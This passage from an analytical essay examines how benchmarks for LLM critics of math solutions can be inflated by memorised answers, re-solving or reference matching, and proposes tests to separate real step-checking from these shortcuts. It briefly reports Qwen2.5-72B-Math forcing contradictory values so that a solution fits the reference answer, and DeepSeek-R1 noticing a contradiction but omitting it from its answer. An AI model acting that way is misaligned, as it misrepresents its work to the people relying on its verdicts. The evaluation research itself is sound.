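The gain is much larger for a critic that solves only 30% of the problems. If it also remembers half of the answers it can't work out, it has the right answer to 65% of them, and its balanced accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.81. The critic would seem fairly capable from that score, but it would get 0.62 on new problems of the same difficulty.

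Contamination of GSM8K is a minor concern when testing today's strongest models. The models that Sun and colleagues tested solved nearly all of the study's GSM8K and MATH problems. Some of those answers may have come from memory, but the GSM1k results suggest that leading models could already solve new grade-school problems in 2024. Even if no GSM8K problems had leaked into their training data, these models could still re-solve them instead of checking the reasoning.

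The leak is more serious for smaller models and harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, so competition questions leak too. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that the problems and standard solutions in the Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench may also be in a critic's training data, though it doesn't measure the effect. A critic that remembers an answer may be able to re-solve a problem it couldn't otherwise solve.

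Memory may also strengthen the correlation between solving and critiquing scores. A model that remembers an answer gets credit both for solving the problem and for judging solutions to it. If some models have seen more of the problems than others, they will score higher on both tasks even if all the models are equally good at mathematics.

But a model doesn't always use its knowledge of a problem when it acts as a critic. *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on MathCheck, a benchmark based on 129 GSM8K problems. Its tasks include solving problems, judging whether a solution's final answer is right, and finding the first wrong step. The table compares DeepSeek-Math-7B before and after its developers trained it heavily on mathematics problems.

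| Task | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 49.8 | 79.5 |
| Judging the final answer | 44.0 | 45.1 |
| Finding the first wrong step | 30.8 | 28.1 |

A model that re-solved each problem and compared answers should have become much better at judging answers once it could produce its own. This model's verdicts barely improved, perhaps because it had trouble following instructions for a task unlike its training. Whatever the reason, remembered answers might help just as little.

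### New solutions to old problems

To reduce the risk of memorised answers, Sun and colleagues took 484 of their 1,001 VAIR items from ProcessBench, which came out in December 2024. The training data of o1, DeepSeek R1 and GPT 5 end before that date, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data end in January 2025. For the other five models, Sun and colleagues assume the developers took reasonable care to exclude benchmarks.

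These dates matter for the solutions and labels in ProcessBench, but the problems come from the public GSM8K and MATH sets. A model whose training data end in 2023 could easily have seen their answers. Using ProcessBench therefore gives little protection against the kind of memory the researchers mention.

They also point out that critics did about equally well on items from ProcessBench and items taken directly from GSM8K and MATH. This counts against memorised worked solutions, because critics that spotted missing or shuffled steps by remembering the published solutions should have done better on the items made from them. It doesn't rule out memorised answers, since the answers to both groups have been public for years.

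Remembered answers are unlikely to have raised the VAIR scores, because a critic that relied on them would accept the flawed solutions. Contamination is a more plausible explanation for some of the low scores than for the high ones.

New problems give better protection than new solutions to old ones. *Reasoning Jury* uses Hard2Verify instead of ProcessBench partly for this reason. But models can train on new problems as soon as they are published, and new problems usually differ in difficulty from the ones they replace.

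### Changing the numbers

A full test for recall would change the numbers in both the problem and the solution, while keeping the reasoning and the error the same. It could work as follows:

1. Choose correct and wrong solutions with trusted first-error labels, and record the critic's verdict and the step it names for each.
2. Replace the numbers in each problem with others of similar size, and calculate the new answer.
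3. Carry the new numbers through the solution, making the same mistake at the same step.
4. Have a person check that the label still holds, since some mistakes give a wrong result only with certain numbers.
5. Ask the model to solve both versions without seeing a solution, to find out whether the new numbers made the problem harder.
6. Run the critic on the new versions, and compare its acceptance rate, rejection rate and accuracy in locating errors with the original results.

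In the ticket problem, the adult price could rise from $12 to $13 and the child price from $7 to $8, which would make the correct total $55. Solution A originally overstated the cost of the adult tickets by $2, so its new first line would be 3 × 13 = 41 and its total would be $57. Solution B would make the same error and then understate the cost of the child tickets by $2, so it would still reach the right answer.

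It would also help to include some wrong solutions that end in the *old* answer. For example, a solution could give 3 × 13 as 34, add $16 for the child tickets and arrive at $50. A critic relying on its memory of the original problem would accept this. The table shows the verdicts to expect from three kinds of critic, assuming they make no other mistakes.

| How the critic judges | Correct solution, new numbers | Wrong solution, new numbers | Wrong solution ending in the old answer |
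|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the old answer | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Works out the new answer | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Checks the steps | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The main sign of recall would be a fall in the acceptance rate on correct solutions when the problems are given new numbers. In the earlier example, the critic that solves 30% of the problems and remembers half of the other answers would accept 65% of the original correct solutions, but at most about 30% of those with new numbers. The critic that solves 95% would fall only from 97.5% to 95%, which could easily be chance with 200 correct solutions.

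A stable score on this test doesn't prove that a critic checks the steps, because a critic could get the same score by working out the new answer. The test would also miss some kinds of memorization. A critic that had memorized a worked solution could apply its method to the new numbers. One that had memorized the label could still name the right step, because the error hasn't moved. Researchers could catch memorized labels by adding a version with the error at a different step and another with no error.

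Nobody seems to have published this test on critics, though researchers have used parts of it. *GeoLaux* (2025) tried a version on models that solve problems, changing the numbers in 159 geometry problems, and the models' scores didn't change significantly. The models almost never gave the old answers, which is good evidence that they weren't reciting them. *GeoLaux* also concludes that its dataset is free from leakage, but a model strong enough to solve both versions would produce the same result even if it had seen the originals.

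*Beyond the Answer Key* includes altered solutions for critics to judge, for example with an extra term added to both sides of an equation. The equation being solved stays the same, so a remembered answer would still be useful.

MathCheck comes closer because it rewrites the problems as well as testing critics. Some rewrites change the wording or add irrelevant information but keep the original answer. Others ask a different question about the same situation, such as how much blue fabric a robe needs instead of how much fabric in total. This makes the old answer useless, but it also changes the reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues used new solutions with new errors. GPT-4o averaged 94.6 on the original problems and 89.6 on those with a different question. These averages combine solving and judging, and the new questions may be harder, so the drop may have nothing to do with memorised answers.

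## What is left to measure once the critic is given the answer?

Remembering the answer gives a critic no advantage if every critic is given it. A benchmark can do this by including a reference solution, which is a trusted worked solution, in the prompt with the solution under review.

Giving the critic the answer sets *s* to 1 in the re-solver model. A critic that only compares final answers will then accept every correct solution and reject every solution with a wrong answer. It can still be wrong about solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, but its verdicts no longer depend on how well it solves problems.

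Suppose no erroneous solution ends in the right answer, and two critics each find the wrong step in 80% of the erroneous solutions they reject. Without the reference solution, the critic that solves 95% of the problems gets an F1 of 0.87 (with *c* = 0.1), and the one that solves half of them gets 0.59 (with *c* = 0.2). With it, both get 0.89. Any remaining difference between critics has to come from the location rate, *l*, or from how well they explain the error.

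### Finding the error with the reference in view

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tried this with six models from 2024 on two sets of incorrect solutions: 1,002 student solutions to GSM8K problems from VtG, and 2,077 solutions to MATH problems from PRM800K. The PRM800K solutions are longer, averaging 13.3 steps to VtG's 5.9.

The critics were told that every solution contained a mistake and only had to name the first wrong step. They did this under three conditions: with no reference, with the dataset's reference solution, and with a corrected version of the student's solution. Each critic wrote the corrected version itself, using the reference and changing only what was wrong. The table shows how often they named the right step.

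| Model | VtG: no reference | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18.3% | – | – | 9.5% | – | – |
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
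| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |

Giving critics the answer raised their accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points, except for Qwen2.5-72B-Math on VtG. Even with it, the best critic missed over a third of the errors in VtG and half of those in PRM800K. Most of the failures must have had a cause other than not knowing the answer.

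The prompt may have been one cause, because it told the critics to write only the step number. None of the six was a reasoning model, so they couldn't write out a comparison of the two solutions before answering. The same models might have done better if the prompt had allowed this, and today's reasoning models might do much better.

Many of the wrong guesses were close. When given the corrected solution, GPT-4o named the right step in 64.6% of VtG solutions and an adjacent step in another 22%. On PRM800K, it was within one step only 61% of the time.

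### Does solving ability still matter?

Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that overall problem-solving ability has little bearing on how accurately a model detects errors. But their results for PRM800K suggest otherwise for most of the models:

| Model | Problems solved alone | Errors located with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 48.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 69.8% | 39.5% |
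| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 43.7% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 85.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 87.3% | 28.5% |

For the first five models, each extra ten points of solving ability is associated with about seven more points of accuracy in locating errors. Only Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers tuned to solve mathematics problems, breaks the pattern. Its result shows that a strong solver can be a poor critic, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

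Qwen may also have struggled with the task itself. On VtG, it did worse when it had the reference, and was close to random guessing with its own corrected solution. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar on MR-GSM8K. When they added worked examples to the prompt, models specialised in mathematics tended to go back to answering the question instead of judging the solution.

The VtG results show no clear link between how well a model solves problems and how well it locates errors, but the models' solving scores there all fall between 77% and 92%. GPT-4o has the lowest score, below Llama3-70B, although it scored 28 points higher than Llama3-70B at solving the harder PRM800K problems. A fault in marking GPT-4o's answers could explain this.

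Srivatsa and colleagues also tested whether each model was better at finding errors on problems it had solved. They measured the link with the φ coefficient, which is 0 if two yes-or-no outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. All 36 combinations of model, dataset and condition gave values below 0.2, which the researchers call weak, but the link was positive and statistically significant at the 1% level in 11 of them.

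Even a weak φ can correspond to a noticeable difference in how often a model locates errors. For Llama3.1-70B on PRM800K with the corrected solution, φ was 0.12. Given the model's overall scores, this implies that it located about 43% of the errors in problems it had solved and 31% in those it had not.

In another analysis, the researchers trained a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict which errors the critics would find. Whether the critic had solved the problem accounted for only 1.1% of the forest's predictive importance. That figure is weak evidence because this measure of importance tends to favor features with many possible values over yes-or-no features such as this one. The forest also fitted the data almost perfectly, so it may have memorised individual cases.

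The ability to solve problems and the ability to criticise solutions should still be somewhat correlated even when every critic has the reference solution, because following a solution takes some of the same knowledge as writing one.

### Correcting the solution first

The corrected solutions were meant to help when a student's solution and the reference use different methods, so that their steps don't line up. In one VtG problem, about kitchens on a space station, the student's solution has six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the reference has three steps and no unknown. The student finds the number of kitchens in each cylindrical structure but forgets to calculate the station's total. A corrected version that keeps the student's method makes this omission easier to see.

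This raised accuracy for most models, by as much as 12 points for Llama3-70B on VtG. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which its developers had tuned for teaching, gained almost nothing.

The gain is hard to interpret, because a model that corrects only what is wrong must already have found the mistake. If it does this perfectly, a simple program could locate the error by comparing the corrected text with the original and finding the first line that differs.

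The critics were often poor even at this comparison. The researchers checked 90 of the corrected solutions by hand, 15 from each model, and judged 94% of those by Llama3.1-405B to be correct at every step. But that model identified the faulty step in only 64.8% of VtG solutions and 47.9% of PRM800K solutions. It apparently corrected many errors that it could not locate. It may also have rewritten some correct steps, which would have made the comparison harder.

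Qwen2.5-72B-Math's corrections were much worse, with only about 70% judged correct. In one case, it left the student's first wrong step unchanged, then gave contradictory values of *x* so that the solution would end in the reference answer. It had done that step correctly when solving the problem alone. Giving a critic the answer can therefore lead it to force the working to fit that answer.

### How the reference changes verdicts

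Srivatsa and colleagues used no error-free solutions, so their results don't show whether a reference stops critics from rejecting correct ones. The earlier *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024) does show this. It collected 270 high-school competition problems and annotated 540 solutions written by four models, marking the first objective mistake in each if there was one. Critics had to copy out the sentence with the first error, or write "No mistake". Each critic judged the solutions both with and without a reference.

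Most of the ten critics either found almost no errors or gave answers in the wrong format. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did well enough to analyse. The rates below come from the published counts and leave out invalid responses.

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Erroneous solutions rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no reference | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-4, reference | 90% | 80% | 32% |
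| GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | 52% | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reference | 79% | 89% | 35% |

The paper's own summary gives lower figures for locating errors than its counts imply, but the reference helps in both.

Giving the critic the reference answer raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 20 to 27 points, but its accuracy in locating errors by only five or six. This fits the re-solver model, in which a critic without the right answer errs mostly by rejecting correct solutions. Having the answer prevents many of those mistakes but doesn't show the critic where an incorrect solution goes wrong.

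Even with the reference, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did more than compare final answers. The published accuracy figures imply that about 29% of the erroneous solutions ended in the right answer, so comparing answers alone would reject at most 71% of them. GPT-4 rejected 80% and GPT-4 Turbo 89%. They also rejected some correct solutions, but too few to explain the difference.

A reference may make weaker critics more lenient. Of the 540 solutions, 444 contained an error, but Llama 3 70B reported errors in only 162 without the reference and 93 with it. It may have stopped checking once an answer matched, or the longer prompt may have made it less accurate.

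### Scoring the location and the reason

A critic can identify the faulty step by luck, or because a number there differs from the reference solution. Both are less likely to work if the critic must also explain why the step is wrong. Zeng and colleagues ask for this explanation in MR-GSM8K, but they don't give the critic a reference solution, so its ability to solve the problem can still affect the result.

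The model-written solutions were sampled with enough randomness that about half reached the right final answer. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor settled disagreements. A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning counts as wrong, so its label must include the first wrong step and the reason it is wrong. A redundant step doesn't count as an error if the solution can still reach the right result. The finished set has 1,428 correct solutions and 1,571 wrong ones.

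The annotators' reasons had to describe the misunderstanding behind a mistake as well as give the right value. In one example from their manual, a solution subtracts an age difference instead of adding it. The reason given is that Raymond is six years older than Samantha, who is 31, so he is 37 and not 25.

The benchmark combines three results into one number, the MR-Score. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the published scores:

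MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × *A*(step) + 0.5 × *A*(reason)

*A*(step) is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic names the first wrong step, and *A*(reason) is the share in which it also gives an acceptable reason. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures the verdicts:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* is the number of correct solutions the critic accepts and *FN* is the number it rejects. *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects and *FP* is the number it accepts. Perfect verdicts score 1 and guessing scores about 0. A critic that rejects nearly everything also scores close to 0, however many wrong solutions it catches.

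GPT-4-Turbo, with no worked examples in its prompt, accepted 69.5% of the correct solutions (about 992) and rejected 91.8% of the wrong ones (about 1,442), for an MCC of 0.633. Of all the wrong solutions, it named the right step in 48.8%, and both named the right step and gave an acceptable reason in 46.3%. With the MCC written as a percentage, its overall score is 0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3, or 50.5.

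A critic that gets every verdict right but never locates an error scores only 20, so the weights limit what a re-solver can earn by comparing final answers. If it also compares intermediate values, it can earn marks for locating the error, and often for explaining it. For example, "The adult tickets cost $36, not $38" is a good explanation of the first mistake in Solution A, and a re-solver could write it without following the student's argument.

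Grading the reasons separates some critics that locate errors about equally well. In an earlier round of tests, Claude 2 located 331 errors and a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for the task located 327. Human graders accepted 185 of Claude's reasons and only 99 of Llama's. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned something about where errors occur without learning to explain them.

### Equal solvers with different scores

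If re-solving determined the MR-Score, models that solve GSM8K equally well should get similar scores. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, give results for two pairs of models that contradict this:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.4% | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.1% | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 24.2 |
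| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 11.0 |

The gaps of 13 and 15 points look too large to be noise. A version of Llama-3.1-70B compressed by storing its parameters less precisely scored 44.2, so changes of three or four points may not mean much.

However, GSM8K accuracy doesn't capture everything a re-solver needs. Nearly half of the MR-GSM8K solutions are for reversed problems, and two models that do equally well on the original problems may differ on these. They may also differ in how well they follow the long instructions.

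Some of the difference could come from a critic's general tendency to accept or reject solutions. When Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, two of them with correct solutions, Claude 3 Haiku's acceptance rate on correct solutions rose from 70.4% to 99.0%, and its rejection rate on wrong ones fell from 51.7% to 8.1%. A critic that solved each problem and compared answers shouldn't have changed its verdicts because of the examples.

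All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in reasoning models released since then.

### What a reference can give away

A critic given a worked reference doesn't need to re-solve the problem, but it can more easily avoid checking the reasoning by comparing the student's numbers with those in the reference. It can find the first slip this way even in Solution B, just as it could if it had memorised the worked solution.

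The kinds of mistake critics made in Srivatsa and colleagues' study suggest that they may look for the first number that differs from the answer they were given. When a student had misunderstood the question, the critics tended to name a step well after the misunderstanding. A critic comparing numbers would also be late, because a misreading may not affect the numbers immediately. But a critic that trusted the student's argument too much could make the same mistake.

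Researchers could measure how much of a critic's score could come from comparing a solution with the reference by scoring a program that flags the first step whose result doesn't appear in the reference. They could also make this comparison less useful by choosing solutions that use a different method from the reference, or by showing critics only the final answer. With only the final answer, all critics would still know the answer but wouldn't be given the intermediate results.

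A critic may reject a valid solution because its method differs from the reference. Mao and colleagues warned critics in the prompt that a correct solution could differ significantly from the reference. GPT-4 still rejected 10% of the correct solutions and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21%, though the study doesn't show how many of these mistakes were due to a different method.

Even a trivial difference in form can mislead a critic. In one MR-GSM8K problem, a student correctly wrote 112 − 3*x* = 85 and found that *x* is 9. GPT-4-Turbo, without a reference, rejected the solution on the grounds that the equation should be 3*x* = 112 − 85, which is the same equation rearranged. A reference in the second form could make this mistake more likely.

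The explanations are also hard to grade. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each critic's reason with the annotator's. Its judgements agreed with those of human graders in 82% of cases, and it was more likely to accept a bad reason than to reject a good one. For example, it accepted 732 of GPT-4's reasons, while people accepted 677. This raised GPT-4's overall MR-Score only slightly, from 49.5 to 51.2.

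A model that grades explanations can also take a shortcut much like re-solving, by checking only whether the critic's corrected value is right. It will then pass a critic that gives the right value but explains the error incorrectly. Human graders could test for this by writing pairs of explanations with the same corrected value, one giving the real cause of the error and the other a false cause, and checking whether the model accepts only the first.

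## Can a benchmark use problems with no answer to match, or problems the critic cannot solve?

A benchmark can leave critics with no answer to compare, instead of giving them all the right answer in a reference solution. It can ask about proofs, use questions that have no consistent answer, or include only problems that the critic can't solve. This often makes labelling harder, because a program may no longer be able to label a solution by its final answer.

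### Proofs instead of answers

*Hard2Verify* uses 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept 200. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps and had the official solutions to refer to. The work took over 500 hours, about two and a half hours per solution.

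In 78.5% of the items, the problem is open-ended and calls for an argument instead of a short answer that a program could check. A critic could still have memorised the official proof, so the researchers go too far when they say that critics can't cheat on these problems by having seen the question or its answer in training. Some competition problems combine a proof with a short answer. One from the 2024 IMO asks for every real number with a certain divisibility property, and the answer is the even integers. Claude's solution left out a case that its proof needed, a gap that knowing the answer wouldn't have exposed, and the critic Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

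The benchmark tested 29 critics, which had to either label every step or identify the first step with an error. For the step labels, it publishes the ordinary and harmonic means of two rates. The last two columns below show the rates, which can be calculated from these means.

| Critic | F1 for the first error | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 94.3% | 78.7% |
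| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.4 | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weak critics here accepted nearly everything, whereas a re-solving critic should err mostly by rejecting correct work. Judging from its scores, Llama-3.3-70B passed about 98% of the flawless solutions when it had to name the first error, and found the error in only about 1% of the others. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 58.0. A critic that relied on comparing answers might do this much worse when it has no answer to compare.

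However, the problems were also harder, the solutions came from stronger models and the marking was stricter. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that doesn't write its own solution, also scored lower, dropping from 78.3 to 37.3, so at least part of the drop is probably unrelated to re-solving.

The paper describes scores like these as far below random guessing, which it puts at 50. That figure is right for a yes-or-no judgement, but a critic that guesses which of nine steps is the first wrong one will rarely be right.

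Roughly, the models that were better at solving very hard problems were also the better critics. Comparing final answers can't explain much of this link, since most of the items are open-ended. A likelier cause is that solving and checking require some of the same knowledge.

### Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

*Hard2Verify* also tested the three models that wrote the solutions as judges of their own work. For each problem, the researchers compared the share of steps a model wrote correctly with the share it labelled correctly. The share labelled correctly was nearly always higher, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that critics needn't be as strong as the models they check.

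In this comparison, a model can check poorly and still seem better at checking than at solving. If it accepts every step of its own solution, the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share it wrote correctly. If it instead rejects just a few more wrong steps than correct ones, its checking score is higher than its solving score.

The rejection rates are more informative when split by which model wrote the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 61.8% of its own wrong steps, but only about 25% of those by Gemini and GPT-5. GPT-5 rejected 79.4% of its own wrong steps, almost the same share as for Claude's. A critic that re-solved the problem and repeated its mistake would have accepted that mistake, so GPT-5 probably did check many of the steps. It may also have found a better proof on its second attempt. Any step that builds on an error counts as wrong, so a critic that finds one error can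 get credit for rejecting several steps.

Removing the final answer doesn't remove every shortcut. Only four of Claude's 72 solutions were entirely correct. A critic that recognised Claude's style could reject all 72 and be right about 68 of them.

How researchers ask for the error also affects a critic's score. When the critic labelled every step and a program picked out the first one marked wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. The researchers suggest that labelling each step makes the critic inspect it more closely. Several weaker critics did worse this way, however.

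*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further by having a language model rewrite a proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules supporting it are correct. In a final call, the model matches the objections to steps in the original proof.

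In one IMO solution, an early result is that a set *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma relies on this to conclude that all the nonzero members of *S* have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since *S* could contain 1 and −2. The critic had the two statements side by side in one module and caught the mistake without needing the final result of the whole problem.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on *Hard2Verify* with GPT-5.4 mini. They ran the critic eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run objected to it. This found about 90% of the wrong steps. Eight runs of an ordinary critic that read the whole proof found about as many, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. The 90% isn't comparable with GPT-5's 78.7%, because pooling several runs can only add objections.

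Modules make it harder to judge a proof by its final result, but a critic can still re-solve a single module by proving its conclusion in its own way, and then approve a bad argument for that conclusion. Part of the benefit came from the rewriting itself, since the model still did better than the ordinary critic when it graded the rewritten proof in a single call.

### Who can label research that is hard to check?

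Unlike competition problems, new research usually has no official solution. For one benchmark, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had posted a revision and said which result was flawed, and used those corrections as labels. In one case, the author withdrew a lemma and wrote that they no longer knew whether the main theorem was true, so no critic could have judged the paper by comparing the theorem with a known answer.

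GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors, even with eight runs pooled. Its false alarms are harder to count, because authors disclose only the errors they know about and choose to mention. An objection that matches no label may be right. The revised papers are also public, so a model could have seen the corrections in training.

Referees can provide fuller labels. Barkallah and colleagues built another benchmark from AI-written proofs for research problems, using reports by two or three mathematicians on each proof. A critic had to locate the error and explain it. With one run of GPT 5.5, the modular method found 66% of the errors and the ordinary critic 54%.

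This benchmark has only 16 proofs and 24 errors, so the gap amounts to about three errors. The researchers kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out the hardest cases. Only three proofs are correct, too few to measure how often a critic rejects sound work. GPT 5.5 combined the human referees' reports into a single list of errors and decided whether a critic's explanation matched an item on it, so a language model influenced both the labels and the scores.

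### Errors that someone has inserted

Researchers can avoid much of this labelling by inserting an error themselves. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this with papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's main claims, then edited passages to undermine one of them. The benchmark has 713 altered papers, each with one inserted error.

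Critics read the whole paper and could return up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance. A critic succeeded if any of the passages it returned matched the inserted error.

| Critic | Found in first three passages | Found in up to ten | Average passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
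| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT 5's 39.1% was the best score in late 2025, but it partly reflects how many passages each critic returned. When critics could return up to ten passages, GPT 5 found nearly twice as many errors as Gemini, but its lead was 3.5 points when the researchers counted only the first three. With a single passage, it found 9.0%. The benchmark has no unaltered papers, so false alarms don't lower a critic's score as long as it returns no more than ten passages.

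There is no final answer to match here, but an inserted error can leave other clues. For example, an edit that changes what an algorithm is meant to do may contradict the running time stated elsewhere in the paper. A critic can then find the edit by looking for inconsistencies, without knowing which version is correct. This check is useful, but it can miss an author's own error if the rest of the paper is consistent with it. The edited passages may also have a recognisable style, as Sun and colleagues suspected of their own model-written solutions. *Hard2Verify* used only mistakes that models had made naturally, partly because inserted mistakes may not resemble natural ones.

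Human annotators judged 57 of a sample of 58 errors to be valid. But conference papers can contain other mistakes, and a critic gets no credit for reporting one of those.

The benchmark could test for clues left by editing by including papers in which the same model rewrote passages without introducing an error. A critic that flagged these passages as often as passages with inserted errors would be detecting the edits, not the mistakes.

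### Questions with no consistent answer

A benchmark can also prevent answer-matching by putting a contradiction in the question. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Premise Critique Benchmark, which alters mathematics problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. In one problem, a library has 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but the German share is also given as 20%. The library has 20 Spanish books if the 10% figure is right and 15 if the 20% figure is right.

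A critic that tries to re-solve this problem has no right answer to find. If it uses the 20% figure, it will accept a solution that ends in 15 and reject one that ends in 20. A critic that reads carefully should reject both, because neither accounts for the contradiction.

But the benchmark asks models to answer these contradictory problems, not to judge solutions to them, and records whether they point out the flaw. DeepSeek-V3 did so most often, in 40.5% of all the flawed items, and o4-mini least often, in 4.0%. When the prompt told models to check for errors, the rates rose to between 53.5% and 77.9%, with o4-mini at 74.2%. So o4-mini could find most of the flaws but hardly ever reported them unless asked.

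A model may also notice a contradiction but leave it out of its answer. One problem says that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which would be 91 yards, but also that she used 182 yards. In its chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 returned to this conflict several times, then chose to ignore the fraction. Its final answer gave a total without mentioning the contradiction. The benchmark counts this as a failure. That is reasonable for a model that answers questions, but it would be misleading as a measure of whether the model can find errors.

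Half of the benchmark is closer to step checking, because it pairs a valid problem with a faulty solution. In some of these items, the model must continue from a partial solution that contains a mistake. In others, it sees a complete but faulty solution and is then asked a related question that doesn't concern the mistake. Models did worst on the partial solutions. However, these problems have answers, so a model could notice the mistake by solving the problem and comparing numbers. It could also correct the mistake without mentioning it and get no credit.

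Researchers could turn the contradictory questions into a critique benchmark by adding solutions that rely on the faulty premises, much as VAIR does with its missing facts. But if every question is flawed, a critic can reject every solution without reading it. The benchmark would then measure whether critics notice bad questions, as Li and colleagues intended, rather than whether they check solutions.

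A better design would give each flawed question two solutions. One would choose a figure and continue, and the other would point out the contradiction and explain why the question has no answer. A critic would have to read both to accept only the second. Adding sound questions would show how often the critic reports contradictions that aren't there, which Li and colleagues don't measure.

### Can a weak critic judge answers it couldn't produce?

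In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to score models without an answer key. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, each wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The models answered one another's questions and criticised the answers to their own. An answer counts as correct unless a critic makes a specific claim of error that the judges uphold.

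The judges are the models not involved in the dispute, and humans decide when those models disagree. The judges must reject a critic's claim if the answer is wrong for a reason other than the one the critic gave. This limits how much a critic gains from re-solving the problem, because getting a different answer isn't enough. The critic still has to find a real fault in the original answer, which it might do by comparing intermediate results.

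In a later analysis, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the source of truth. It judged 15.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers correct, but agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. For each of the eight models, it agreed with between 88% and 96% of the critiques. The researchers conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

That conclusion depends on which critiques they counted, and they don't specify this. Only eight of GPT-3.5's 44 questions passed the study's quality checks, so GPT-3.5 would have judged at most 56 answers to those questions in the main round. The figure may also include critiques from the quality checks, where each model's proposed answer to its own question had to survive criticism from the others.

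The published scores suggest that nearly all the agreement was on the positive verdict. Marro and colleagues report an ordinary F1, which does not count cases where the critic and GPT-5.4 both reach the negative verdict. If there are no such cases and the agreement rate is *p*, F1 equals 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For GPT-3.5, this formula gives 0.976, which is the published score. For the other seven models, it matches the published scores to within about 0.001.

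A critic that always gave the most common verdict would therefore have agreed with GPT-5.4 at least about as often as GPT-3.5 did. The 95.3% figure is very weak evidence that GPT-3.5 can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In the main study, critics claimed that 618 answers were wrong, and the judging models unanimously upheld 566 of these claims. This high agreement is less surprising if the count covers only claims of error. A critic can be reliable when it claims an error and still miss many others, and the protocol didn't further examine answers that a critic accepted.

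Some wrong answers survived. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that the two answers contradicted each other in 4.2% of pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that critics missed errors, but it doesn't show which critics missed them.

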